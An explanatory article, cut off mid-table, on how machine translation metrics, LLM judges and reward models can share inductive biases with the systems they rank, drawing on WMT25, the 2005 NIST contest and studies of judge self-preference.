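# When evaluation metrics share the inductive biases of the systems they rank

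## Machine translation systems, and the metrics and judges that score them

Researchers compare machine translation systems mainly with metrics, which are automatic procedures that score the quality of a system's output. At the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a large yearly contest, a ranking averaged from five metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT first for English to Japanese. But professional translators and linguists who rated the outputs placed it between eighth and twelfth among 19 entries, as Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025).

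One reason metrics and human readers can disagree is that a metric and a translation system sometimes start from the same assumptions about what a translation looks like. An inductive bias is the set of built-in assumptions that make a method prefer some outputs over others before it sees the evidence. Every method needs one, because a finite set of examples never determines how to treat a sentence outside the set. A shared bias is an error in a metric's assumptions that raises the scores of systems built or trained like the metric. The term does not imply intent. Metric interference can inflate scores more directly. It occurs when developers use a metric to build a system, and they or others then evaluate the system with the same metric or a closely related one.

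The problem also affects chatbots and other language models, because developers now score them largely with language models. Machine translation has the longest record of it. WMT and its predecessor workshops have compared systems since 2006, and their organisers have kept asking people to check the metrics' results.

### Four kinds of translation system

A rule-based system translates with dictionaries and grammar rules that linguists write by hand. The historical survey *Machine Translation* describes the "transfer" design, which uses one dictionary for each language, a bilingual dictionary that links their base forms, and separate grammars for analysing the source sentence, converting its structure and generating the target sentence. Apertium, a platform for building such systems, runs text through eight or more modules in sequence. Early modules list the possible analyses of each word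 and pick a part of speech, and later ones rearrange groups of words and supply the right endings. Rule-based systems are still used for languages with little written text. *Precision over Scale* (2026) describes a Polish–Silesian Apertium translator with 31,757 word pairs and 2,349 rules, and the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* includes an Apertium system for Northern Sámi and English. Rule-based output tends to be literal and consistent, but it often contains mistranslated idioms and ambiguous words. Nothing in the process favours the phrases that human translators habitually use.

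Phrase-based statistical systems, the dominant kind in the 2000s, learn from a large collection of texts paired with human translations. The training software aligns the words of each pair and extracts a table of short phrases with their translations and frequencies. To translate a new sentence, the system cuts it into phrases, looks up candidate translations for each, and searches for the combination with the highest total score:

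score(e, f) = Σₖ λₖ hₖ(e, f)

Here f is the source sentence, e a possible translation, and each hₖ a feature, such as how often a phrase pair occurred in training or how common the resulting word sequences are in the target language. The weight λₖ determines how much each feature counts. Developers usually set the weights by minimum error rate training, which searches for the weights whose output gets the best metric score on a tuning set. In practice that metric was BLEU, as Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) explain in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*. The output reads well for a few words at a stretch, but a whole sentence may lack a verb or have an adjective that doesn't agree with its noun.

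Neural systems replaced phrase tables with a single network in the second half of the 2010s. The classic design has an encoder, which turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which writes the translation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the decoder assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the source x and everything written so far:

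P(y | x) = Πₜ P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Training a translation system raises the probability it assigns to the human translations in its data. Since each token depends on the full sentence so far, the output is usually grammatical. Its typical faults are missing clauses and plausible but incorrect words, which are harder to notice than grammatical errors.

Large language model systems also write token by token, generally with a decoder alone. Their developers first train them on huge amounts of general text in many languages. A user can then prompt one for a translation, but developers who want a dedicated translator train it further on translation pairs, and often on pairs of better and worse translations. Nearly all the outside submissions to WMT25 used a large language model. These models can use context from other paragraphs, though some do this much better than others. When the organisers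 prompted general models, GPT-4.1 translated 97.1% of the material as whole documents and Llama 3.1 8B only 27.1%. Some models copied the source text, and others wrote in a neighbouring language, such as Swahili instead of Maasai or Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian.

Different kinds of system can make the same kinds of error. For English to Serbian, a translation researcher re-annotated 40 of the WMT25 documents, marking unusually idiomatic passages as well as errors. GemTrans, a system built on Google's Gemma 3 language model, had more idiomatic wording than the human translation (5.67% of words against about 4.2%). It also had errors in 9.6% of its words, and many were the agreement errors that Kocmi and colleagues associate with the old statistical systems. This is one annotator's reading of a small sample, but it means that a metric that spots such errors well is still useful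 on current systems.

### BLEU, and what it counts

*Bleu* (Papineni et al., 2002) introduced the metric that the field used for most of the next two decades. BLEU compares a system's output with one or more human translations of the same text, called references. It counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words, for n from one to four, treating punctuation marks as words. The precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also appear in a reference, with counts summed over the whole test set. BLEU clips the matches, so a word that occurs twice in the output but at most once in any reference earns one match.

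Precision alone would favour very short outputs, which have few chances to be wrong. BLEU therefore multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, where c is the length of the output and r the length of the reference closest to it (both summed over the test set):

BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

BLEU = BP × exp(Σₙ wₙ log pₙ)

With the usual equal weights, wₙ = 1/4, the second factor is the fourth root of p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄, as in *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013). Scores range from 0 to 1.

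Callison-Burch and colleagues analyze a sentence about a prisoner named Orejuela from a 2005 evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute. The machine output is "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane ..." It has 18 tokens, including punctuation. One of the four reference translations reads in part "Orejuela appeared calm while being escorted to the plane".

| Sequence length | Matched | In the output | Precision | Examples of matches |
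|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 18 | 0.83 | calm; plane; Miami |
| 2 | 10 | 17 | 0.59 | appeared calm; he was |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 0.31 | to the American |
| 4 | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | to the American plane |

The three unmatched tokens are "when", "taken" and the second comma, which clipping removes from the match count. One reference has 18 tokens, like the candidate, so c equals r, the exponent is zero and the brevity penalty is 1. BLEU is the fourth root of 0.83 × 0.59 × 0.31 × 0.20, or about 0.42. The missing verb after "will" reduces the number of matches, but a harmless change of wording could reduce it just as much.

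The same sentence shows how little BLEU constrains word order. Ten of its adjacent word pairs match a reference, and splitting the sentence at every pair that doesn't match gives eight blocks. Shuffling those blocks preserves every match, so at least 8! = 40,320 arrangements score as well as the original, including one that starts "which will he was". BLEU also gives no credit for a synonym that isn't in the references, and dropping the key noun of a sentence lowers the score no more than dropping an article.

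BLEU's inductive bias is that good translations share short word sequences with human ones. A phrase-based system builds its output from such sequences, copied from human translations, and its developers have usually optimised it against BLEU as well. A rule-based system has neither advantage. BLEU may still be fair to rule-based systems, since people may well prefer familiar phrases too, and Papineni and colleagues found that BLEU agreed with human judgments when it ranked five Chinese-to-English systems. The bias is a problem only where BLEU scores and human judgments disagree, as they did in several contests of the 2000s.

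### Metrics, judges and reward models made from neural networks

A neural metric is a network trained to predict human quality ratings. Developers start with a model pretrained on text in many languages (XLM-RoBERTa for COMET, mT5 for Google's MetricX) and add an output layer that returns one number. They then train it on translations that people have scored, mostly from past WMT contests, to bring its number closer to the human score. Its input also includes the reference translation and, in COMET's case, the source sentence. Such a metric can credit a synonym that BLEU would miss, because its base model represents words with similar meanings in similar ways.

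A neural metric also inherits the gaps of its base model, including its tokeniser, the component that splits text into pieces, which handles some scripts badly. In two papers from Machine Translate's programme, Salvin and Hingmire study a bias between scripts that the tokeniser creates when COMET scores Indian languages, and Mishra, Sharma and Khetarpaul study characters that a tokeniser deletes, which the metric therefore cannot judge. The metric is also shaped by the tastes of the people whose ratings it was trained on and by the mix of systems that entered the contests they rated. If those systems were older, it has had little chance to learn the faults of newer ones. Harder texts also tend to get lower ratings, and a neural metric can learn this pattern as well as translation quality. The WMT25 organisers relied on the same pattern when they chose difficult test documents with a network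 trained to predict quality scores from the source text alone.

Quality estimation metrics score a translation from its source text alone, avoiding the need for human references, which are slow and expensive to produce. CometKiwi, a relative of COMET, is the common example. Although CometKiwi receives no label for the target language, Kocmi and colleagues found that it gave copied source text an average score of only 0.23, against 0.55 for the human translation, with mixtures of the two in between. Output in a closely related language is harder to catch, and they expect quality estimation to overlook a system that writes Modern Standard Arabic when the contest requires Egyptian.

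A language model judge is a large language model prompted to score an output or choose between two, and it needs no training on ratings. The WMT25 ranking used a prompt called GEMBA-ESA with two judges, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A. The prompt gave each judge the source and the translation without a reference, and it named the target language so that fluent text in the wrong language would not score well. The judges' standards come from the text and feedback used to train the underlying models. Both models also competed as translators, which matters because experiments have found self-preference in judges, a tendency to rate their own outputs above their independently measured quality.

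Results from WMT25 suggest that a judge can inherit its underlying model's weakness in particular languages. When Command A and GPT-4.1 judged the human reference translations, Command A's scores were lower by 15.04 points for Icelandic, 12.36 for Estonian and 7.83 for Serbian. Those are the three target languages for which Cohere had not optimised the model, and the average gap across the remaining languages was 4.90. Human raters gave the Icelandic reference 87.5 points and the best machine translation system 77.6, so Command A was probably underrating good Icelandic. Japanese is an exception to the pattern, because Command A supports it and the gap was still 8.91.

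Reward models come from the training of chatbots. Their makers start with a language model, replace its final layer with one that returns a single number r, and collect pairs of outputs in which a person (or another model) has picked the better one. They usually assume that the chance of preferring output a to output b depends on the difference between the scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

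Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so a reward of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with another reward. Developers then train a second model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Like a metric, a reward model inherits the tendencies of its base model and the preferences of whoever made the choices, including any preference for long or confident-sounding outputs.

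Metrics and reward models are closely related. *Remedy* (2025) presents a translation metric trained as a reward model on human preferences, and metrics are often used as rewards to train translation systems. The makers of Shy-hunyuan-MT used reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model towards outputs with higher rewards. The rewards came from XCOMET-XXL, a large neural metric, and from a GEMBA prompt given to the language model DeepSeek V3. The WMT25 automatic ranking included a smaller version of XCOMET and GEMBA prompts for two other models. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this overlap may explain why the system did so much better on the metrics than in human evaluation.

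### Letting a metric choose the output

A team can optimise against a metric without training anything. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses the metric to choose among a system's own drafts, and the metric that makes the choice is called the utility metric. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, describe the procedure:

1. Sample n candidate translations of the same source sentence from the system.
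2. Take one candidate and score it with the utility metric against each of the others, as if they were reference translations.
3. Average those scores, and do the same for every candidate.
4. Output the candidate with the highest average.

Suppose a system produces three English candidates for a French sentence: (A) "He took the plane last night", (B) "He took a plane last night" and (C) "He took the plane yesterday morning". Suppose also that a very crude utility metric scores each candidate by the share of its six words that also occur in the sentence it is compared with.

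| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 5/6 | 4/6 | 0.75 |
| B | 5/6 | – | 3/6 | 0.67 |
| C | 4/6 | 3/6 | – | 0.58 |

A wins because it is most like the other candidates. The method is based on the idea that a good system's samples cluster around good translations, so the most typical one is a safe choice. But if the French sentence says *hier matin*, "yesterday morning", only C is right, and the procedure still outputs A. Real utility metrics are far better than word overlap, and some use the source sentence, but they don't eliminate this weakness. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that MBR decoding favours candidates that are fluent but inaccurate.

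They sampled 128 candidates per sentence, which means more than 16,000 comparisons each time. Quality estimation decoding, a related method, needs less compute because it scores each candidate once against the source and keeps the best. Both methods select for whatever the chosen metric scores highly, including mistakes. If the same metric is then used to evaluate the output, a higher score is guaranteed for quality estimation decoding and close to guaranteed for MBR.

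Eleven of the 36 teams at WMT25 reported MBR decoding and nine reported quality estimation separately. The organisers published their automatic results before the human ones, in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), and warned that the ranking might favour systems that use either method to choose their output.

### The human yardsticks

Showing that a metric overrates a system requires another measure of quality, which in translation has nearly always been human ratings. In the NIST evaluations of the mid-2000s, two judges each scored every sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy. They judged fluency first, seeing only the machine's output, on a scale from "Incomprehensible" to "Flawless English". They then saw a reference translation and scored adequacy, meaning how much of the reference's content the output expressed, from none to all. The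 judges never consulted the original Arabic or Chinese, so an error in the reference could distort the adequacy score. Direct Assessment, a later method, asks for a single score from 0 to 100, and its raters have often been crowd workers.

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error in a translation instead of giving an overall score. They label each error minor or major and assign it a category such as mistranslation or grammar. A formula then adds up the penalties. In a common version, a minor error counts for one point and a major error for five, with a maximum of 25, so a passage with one mistranslated clause (major) and two clumsy phrases (minor) gets a penalty of seven. (WMT prints MQM scores as negative numbers, with zero as the best.) *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) established the method with a large study of ten top entries, including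 human translations, in English–German and Chinese–English. It also found that metrics built on pretrained networks could outperform human crowd workers, which means crowd ratings are not much use for checking those metrics. Researchers have since tended to treat MQM as the most reliable human method.

MQM is also slow, so for most language pairs WMT25 used a cheaper compromise, Error Span Annotation (ESA). Annotators highlight each error and mark it minor or major, without categorizing it, then score the passage from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first should make the scores more consistent. For English to Japanese, the human translation averaged 89.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 85.8 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 79.9. The contest reports ranks as ranges because some gaps are too small to trust. Each range extends up and down from the system's own position until it reaches a system whose scores differ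 significantly. Shy-hunyuan-MT's range was eight to twelve, which means the ratings separated it from the top seven systems but not clearly from its closest neighbours.

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) revised the method by showing annotators several translations of a document side by side and tying the scores to descriptions. A score of 85 to 100 means that the translation conveys the full meaning in natural language, and a score of 20 or below means that it needs to be completely retranslated. Annotators took 53.7 seconds per passage when they saw three translations together, compared with 77.8 seconds when they saw one at a time. Two annotators' scores for the same passage also differed less, by an average of 17 points instead of 20. For its 2026 contest, WMT (2026) planned side-by-side ratings of every submitted system except obviously broken ones, and decided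 not to publish a preliminary ranking from automatic metrics.

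## How a shared bias changes a ranking

A metric can have a bias and still rank every system correctly. To see when the order goes wrong, split the score m that a metric gives a system into three parts:

m = q + b + e

Here q is the system's true quality, b is the metric's bias for or against that system, and e is noise from the particular sentences in the test set. If system A is better than system B, the gap between their scores is

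m(A) − m(B) = [q(A) − q(B)] + [b(A) − b(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)]

Leaving noise aside, the metric ranks the worse system first when

b(B) − b(A) > q(A) − q(B)

B ranks higher if its advantage in bias exceeds its deficit in quality. A bias that raises both scores equally doesn't affect the ranking, but a small difference in bias is enough to reverse the ranking of two systems of nearly equal quality.

Noise averages out as the test set grows, but bias doesn't. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, estimated how much each contributes to a metric's errors. BLEU and the human ratings favored different systems in 14.1% of 1,324 pairs of systems that translated into English at WMT between 2016 and 2019. By resampling the sentences and ratings, Wei and Jia estimated that BLEU would still get 12.7% of the pairs wrong with an unlimited test set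 and perfectly precise ratings, so a longer test would have removed very little of the error.

### Bias within and between families

The numbers in the following table are invented. The metric adds 8 points of bias to the score of each of three phrase-based systems (P1 to P3) and none to the scores of three rule-based systems (R1 to R3). The scores contain no noise.

| System | True quality | Bias | Metric score | True rank | Metric rank |
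|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3 | 74 | 0 | 74 | 1 | 2 |
| R2 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 2 | 4 |
| P3 | 68 | 8 | 76 | 3 | 1 |
| R1 | 66 | 0 | 66 | 4 | 6 |
| P2 | 64 | 8 | 72 | 5 | 3 |
| P1 | 60 | 8 | 68 | 6 | 5 |

P3 beats R3 because its 8-point advantage in bias exceeds its 6-point deficit in quality. P2 is 10 points worse than R3, so it stays behind.

Testing this metric on the phrase-based systems alone would not reveal a problem. All three have the same bias, so it cancels when their scores are compared, and the correlation between metric score and quality is 1. The same is true of the rule-based systems. Across all six systems, the correlation is only 0.51, and it would be 0.08 if the bias were 12 points instead of 8. Readers can therefore learn little about a metric from a published correlation without a list of the systems tested.

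Callison-Burch and colleagues reported a collapse of this kind in a 2005 contest where people had helped produce one of the entries. Milder versions appear in later data. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (Wei, 2019) examines a WMT17 task in which every team trained the same neural English-to-Czech model under different settings. BLEU scores followed human ratings much more closely in this task than among the varied systems of the main contest. Wei's explanation is that systems with the same architecture make similar mistakes, so human raters penalise them to a similar degree. The practical advice is to use BLEU mainly to compare systems of the same type.

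In *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024) estimated b for individual systems. They studied XCOMET, the metric that correlated best with human ratings at WMT23, using 15 Chinese-to-English systems with MQM scores. They pooled the systems to find which human score usually goes with each XCOMET score. They then converted each system's XCOMET scores to the human scale and subtracted the human score that system had received.

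| System | Human score | Estimated bias | Human rank | XCOMET rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT | −2.10 | −0.82 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT4-5shot | −2.31 | −0.49 | 2 | 1 |
| ONLINE-M | −5.43 | 0.53 | 12 | 15 |
| NLLB-MBR-BLEU | −6.36 | 1.63 | 14 | 14 |
| NLLB-Greedy | −6.57 | 2.00 | 15 | 12 |

GPT4-5shot was about 0.2 points worse than Lan-BridgeMT but had a 0.33-point advantage in bias, so XCOMET ranked it first. The two NLLB entries use the same Meta translation model but differ in how they choose the output. Their biases are similar, but the gap between those biases is still larger than the 0.21-point gap in quality, so XCOMET reversed their order as well. Bias cancels within a family only to the extent that it is constant. ONLINE-A had almost no bias (−0.03) but fell from sixth to eighth because two close rivals had positive biases.

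Some of the spread in these estimates would appear with any imprecise metric, because converting scores through a pooled curve pulls poor systems' scores up towards the average and good systems' scores down. That should shrink the gaps without reordering the systems, so it doesn't explain the reversals. The estimates also don't show where a bias comes from, and the metric may not share it with the systems.

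### Three routes to a shared bias

A metric may favor a system because both rely on the same features. BLEU, for example, counts short word sequences, and phrase-based systems build their output from such sequences. This bias can arise without shared training data or tuning to the metric. To test for it, an experimenter can replace words in the outputs with equally good synonyms and score them again. If human ratings stay the same but the phrase-based systems lose their lead under BLEU, the lead came from the sequences that BLEU counts.

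The metric and the system may instead share a base model or training data. If both learned from the same texts that an idiom should be translated literally, the system will make the mistake and the metric will miss it. The cleanest test is to rebuild the metric on a different base model, using the same human ratings, and see whether the advantage moves to systems that share the new base. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends a simpler test, which is to record the language model underlying each system and each judge, then count how often judges favour systems built on their own model. It also warns that different models' training texts overlap, so the bias may persist even when developers reserve one model for judging. A null result in this simpler test is hard to interpret, because models treated as unrelated may share the bias too.

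Optimisation against the metric is the easiest cause to isolate, because the experimenter can compare the same system before and after tuning. Both versions have the same architecture and base model, so bias from those sources largely cancels. If the score on the tuning metric rises by more than human ratings justify, the excess is due to optimisation. The excess should grow with stronger tuning, such as more candidates in MBR decoding, and if the system is tuned to a different metric, the excess should appear on that metric. Several experiments on metric interference use this design.

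An ordinary contest varies all of these at once. A phrase-based system with weights tuned to BLEU has two sources of bias, its design and its tuning, and only a comparison with an untuned version of the same system would show how much each contributes. Likewise, WMT25 had no version of Shy-hunyuan-MT trained without metrics as rewards, so we can't tell from the contest how much those rewards raised its automatic rank.

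### The argument against metrics without references

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that a bias towards similar systems is built into every quality estimation metric, which they call a reference-free metric. Their argument has four steps:

1. A translation system consists of a function that scores a possible translation y of a source text x, plus a search for the y with the highest score.
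2. A reference-free metric also computes a score from x and y alone, so it could serve as the scoring function of a translation system.
3. Some output must therefore have the highest possible score under the metric. No competing system can beat it, however good its translations are.
4. Outputs that resemble this favourite will tend to score well, and a translation that improves on it will lose points for being different.

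Metrics that use references escape step 2, because a system has no access to the reference when it translates.

The clearest case is Prism-src, a metric that is itself a translation model. Its score is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the words of a translation, so values nearer zero are better. To find the outputs it scores highest, Deutsch and colleagues had the model translate. For a German sentence about a man who isn't ill but has a *mächtigen Kater* (a bad hangover, though *Kater* also means tomcat), it produced "he has only one powerful cat". Prism-src scored this translation −0.4 and the correct human translation −1.6.

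They repeated the exercise on the WMT19 contest data. For COMET-QE, a metric trained on human ratings, they generated candidate translations with Facebook's WMT19 system and kept the highest-scoring one. This raised the best German-to-English score from 0.347 to 0.478. They also tested QuestEval, a metric for summaries, by picking sentences from the source document one at a time to maximise its score. In every dataset, the optimised outputs came first under the metric they were optimised for, but they were often average or worse under metrics that use references. Prism-src also scored many ordinary systems above the human translation. COMET-QE did this less, perhaps because its training data included ratings of human translations.

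In a last experiment, Deutsch and colleagues tested step 4 by treating the outputs each metric scored highest as reference translations and measuring how closely every system's output matched them. This similarity had an average correlation of 0.95 with the systems' Prism-src scores, 0.92 with their COMET-QE scores and 0.88 with their QuestEval scores.

The first three steps are sound, but they would also apply to a perfect metric, which has a highest-scoring output too and is right to score similar systems highly. The charge of bias depends on the fourth step, which the correlations alone don't establish. If the highest-scoring output is a reasonable translation, good systems will resemble it more than bad ones do, and similarity will track the score even without bias. A proper test would compare systems of equal human-rated quality that differ in how much they resemble that output. The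 claim that the optimised outputs were mediocre also lacks support from human ratings, which Deutsch and colleagues considered too expensive to collect.

Agrawal, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation*, came closer to a proper test of whether a metric favours systems like itself. They built a larger version of Prism, had it translate the WMT19 texts, and identified the contest systems whose output was most and least like its own. A biased metric should have ranked the closest system higher than human raters did and the farthest one lower. Instead, it made mistakes in both directions, with no clear pattern. Measured by BLEU, the model was only a middling translator for most language pairs. Yet it correctly ordered 88% of the 885 pairs of systems that human ratings clearly separated, about the same as BLEU's 87%.

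Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists and that Agrawal and colleagues merely found no harm to the rankings. But harm to the rankings is what matters when the goal is to rank systems. A better reason for caution about the finding is that the test had little chance of detecting a problem. Agrawal and colleagues' model was trained on many languages, and its output was unlike that of most contestants, so few systems were similar enough to benefit. They also tried a dedicated English–German model similar to the WMT19 winner, and its scores had a correlation of 0.913 with human ratings, compared with 0.806 for BLEU. This higher correlation isn't evidence against bias either, because a bias towards the system that deserves to win makes a metric look more accurate.

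Reference-free metrics can also be more reliable than BLEU in ordinary comparisons. According to *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024), a gap of about 0.9 points on CometKiwi agreed with human judgment 90% of the time, while BLEU never reached that rate, even with gaps of 6 points. Deutsch and colleagues have shown convincingly that developers can exploit reference-free metrics, but not that these metrics misrank systems that were not optimised for them. Their reasoning also applies to language model judges that see no reference, such as the two in the WMT25 ranking.

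### Why averaging similar judges helps little

An obvious response to one judge's bias is to average several judges. Suppose that each of k judges makes errors with variance σ², and that the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of the average contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

[kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²] / k² = σ² × [r + (1 − r)/k]

With five judges and r = 0.6, the bracket on the right equals 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68, so the four extra judges remove only about a third of the error variance. They would remove four fifths if all five judges' errors were independent (r = 0). Adding more judges hardly helps, because the bracket can never fall below r. With a hundred judges it is still 0.604.

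The reciprocal of the bracket is the number of independent judges that would do equally well, about 1.5 in this example. Real panels are not much better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine language models from seven families, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding one from a family already on the panel.

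*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* reports that, for almost all languages, the two language model judges correlated more strongly with each other than any other pair of metrics in the automatic ranking. For Czech to German, their correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.40 between Command A and XCOMET. But these are correlations between scores, which should agree to some extent if both judges can recognise a good translation. The formula uses the correlation between the judges' errors, which can only be measured with an independent measure of quality.

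Averaging judges' scores does not reduce a bias that every judge shares equally. If five judges each gave the phrase-based systems in the invented table 8 extra points, the average would still include all 8. Adding one unbiased judge would reduce the bonus to 6.7 points, and P3 would still beat R3. Adding a second would restore the correct order.

### Bias or deserved preference

The main objection to this argument is that a metric may favour systems similar to itself because they are better. A strong language model probably writes good translations and also recognises them. The metric's scores alone cannot show whether a system scored well because of bias or quality. In the invented table, moving the 8 points from the bias column to the quality column would leave every metric score unchanged, but P3 would then have a true quality of 76 and deserve first place.

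Legitimate self-preference is easiest to separate from bias when answers are either right or wrong. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had language models compare their own answers with other models' on mathematics, factual questions and programming. They call a judge's preference for its own answer legitimate if that answer is correct and the other is wrong, and harmful if the reverse is true. On mathematics problems where only one answer was correct, the largest Qwen2.5 model was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. A judge's self-preference can therefore be mostly legitimate even when the judge misses most of its own errors.

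Even the 86% may not be favouritism. A model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only the judge's extra preference for its own wrong answer counts as self-preference. With this control, about half of the results from four earlier studies lost statistical significance. Such comparisons should also hide who wrote each answer, because *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score regardless of its real source.

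Translations and summaries have no answer key, so the independent measure is usually a human rating. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted rating from the score that a judge gives its own output. The difficulty is that a judge who is generous to everyone would look biased. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, avoid this by fitting a regression to the scores that each judge gives to many models. In simplified form:

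judge's score = α + β × human rating + γ (if the output is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from a related model) + error

The constant α captures the judge's general leniency, and β measures how closely its scores follow human ratings. The coefficients γ and λ measure how much higher the judge scores its own outputs and those of related models than other outputs that people rated equally good.

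The regression works only if the human ratings don't share the judge's bias. If raters and judge both overrate fluent but inaccurate text, the regression will count the error as quality. The ratings must also measure the same kind of quality as the judge's scores. A judge that likes long outputs more than people do will seem to favour itself if its own outputs are long. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that imprecise ratings are also a problem, because they capture only part of the real difference in quality. Part of a good model's real advantage is then counted in γ as bias.

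Wei and Jia calculated that detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point scale takes at least 10,000 ratings, even from annotators who always give a sentence the same score. The number required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so about 400 might be enough for a five-point gap. A modest human study can therefore reveal a large bias, but it can't rank systems as close as the top five Chinese-to-English systems at WMT19, which were less than three points apart.

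## Translation contests scored with BLEU, 2003 to 2017

In 2005 NIST held a contest in Arabic-to-English translation, using 100 news articles and four human reference translations of each. NIST (2005) published BLEU scores for every entry. Human judges also scored seven of the entries for fluency and adequacy, and the entry they rated best ranked sixth of the seven on BLEU.

Google's system had the highest BLEU score, 0.513, and the next four scored between 0.435 and 0.466. The judges' favourite, from the company Linear B, scored 0.430, and only the University of Edinburgh's system scored lower, at 0.397.

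Callison-Burch and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a sentence about Iran. In the reference translation, Iran announced that Kharazi would boycott a conference after Jordan's king accused Iran of "meddling" in Iraq. Linear B's version conveyed all of this but used "will not attend" for "would boycott" and "interfering" for "meddling". The system ranked second by BLEU omitted the boycott. Its sentence begins "Iran has already stated that Kharazi's statements to the conference because of".

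| | Linear B | Second on BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Single words matched | 24 | 27 |
| Two-word sequences matched | 19 | 20 |
| Three-word sequences matched | 15 | 15 |
| Four-word sequences matched | 12 | 10 |
| Adequacy, from two judges | 5 and 4 | 3 and 2 |
| Fluency, from two judges | 5 and 4 | 3 and 2 |

Across the seven entries, BLEU predicted the human scores poorly. R², the square of the correlation, was 0.14 for adequacy and 0.002 for fluency. Without Linear B, it was 0.87 and 0.742. Seven points are very few, and leaving out the worst-fitting one nearly always improves the fit. But there was a reason apart from the fit to treat Linear B separately, since the other six entries were all phrase-based systems trained on the same collection of translated text, and most had weights tuned to BLEU.

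### The objection that people had helped

Human editors helped produce Linear B's entry. Callison-Burch explains in *Linear B System Description for the 2005 NIST MT Evaluation Exercise* that they were English speakers who knew no Arabic. They corrected the output of Edinburgh's system for some articles, and for others they picked phrases from a chart of possible translations and edited the result. They could also look up names on Google. Edinburgh's version of one headline read "The Group Include Blue Whiting by the Assassination of the Council Governorate". The edited version began "Mussab Group Claims Credit For The Assassination".

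NIST listed Linear B's entry separately and said it wasn't directly comparable with the others, because the editors knew about events after the cut-off date for training data. That is a good reason not to award it first place in a contest for automatic systems. But BLEU is supposed to measure the quality of a text regardless of who produced it, so the editors' knowledge doesn't justify how BLEU scored the entry.

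The objection limits what the case can show about shared bias. Linear B started from phrase-based output, so its entry was not a different kind of system the way a rule-based one would be. BLEU even partly reflected the editors' work, since their entry scored 0.033 higher than Edinburgh's unedited one. It failed when used to compare the edited text with the output of five other teams' systems. Those systems may have benefited from their design, their tuning, or simply output that shared more of the references' wording than the edited text did.

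### Systran against two statistical systems

Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison without human editors. They used Systran, a commercial rule-based translator, and two phrase-based systems of their own, both trained on Europarl, a collection of translated proceedings of the European Parliament. They trained the first on all the French–English text, 14 to 15 million words in each language. For the second, they trained several systems on smaller portions and kept one that used only 1/64 of the text, because its BLEU score was slightly higher than Systran's.

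Three judges then rated each system's translations of 300 French sentences. If BLEU treated the two kinds of system alike, Systran and the small statistical system should have received similar ratings. Instead, Callison-Burch and colleagues found that BLEU "vastly underestimates" Systran's quality. (Systran had also entered the NIST contest, where its Arabic score of 0.108 was about a fifth of Google's. They report no human scores for that entry, so it isn't clear how much of the gap it deserved.)

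The test text weakens this comparison because all the sentences came from Europarl, and both statistical systems had learned from earlier translations of the same kind of speech. They could reproduce the Parliament's customary wording, while Systran might choose an equally good synonym that didn't match the reference. In that case, the statistical systems' advantage would come from training data that resembled the references and would be weak evidence for phrase-based design.

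A contest the same year tested this explanation. Koehn and Monz (2006), in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*, report on 14 teams. Most used phrase-based systems, but one, Systran, used a rule-based system that nobody had tuned to Europarl. The test set contained 2,000 Europarl sentences and 1,064 sentences from newspaper-style editorials, a late addition that the teams didn't know about. Participants judged the translations, but never their own institution's. In the table, an adequacy of zero is average for the sentences judged, BLEU is multiplied by 100, and some ranks are ranges, as at WMT25.

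| Direction | Text | Systran's adequacy | Adequacy rank | Systran's BLEU | BLEU rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
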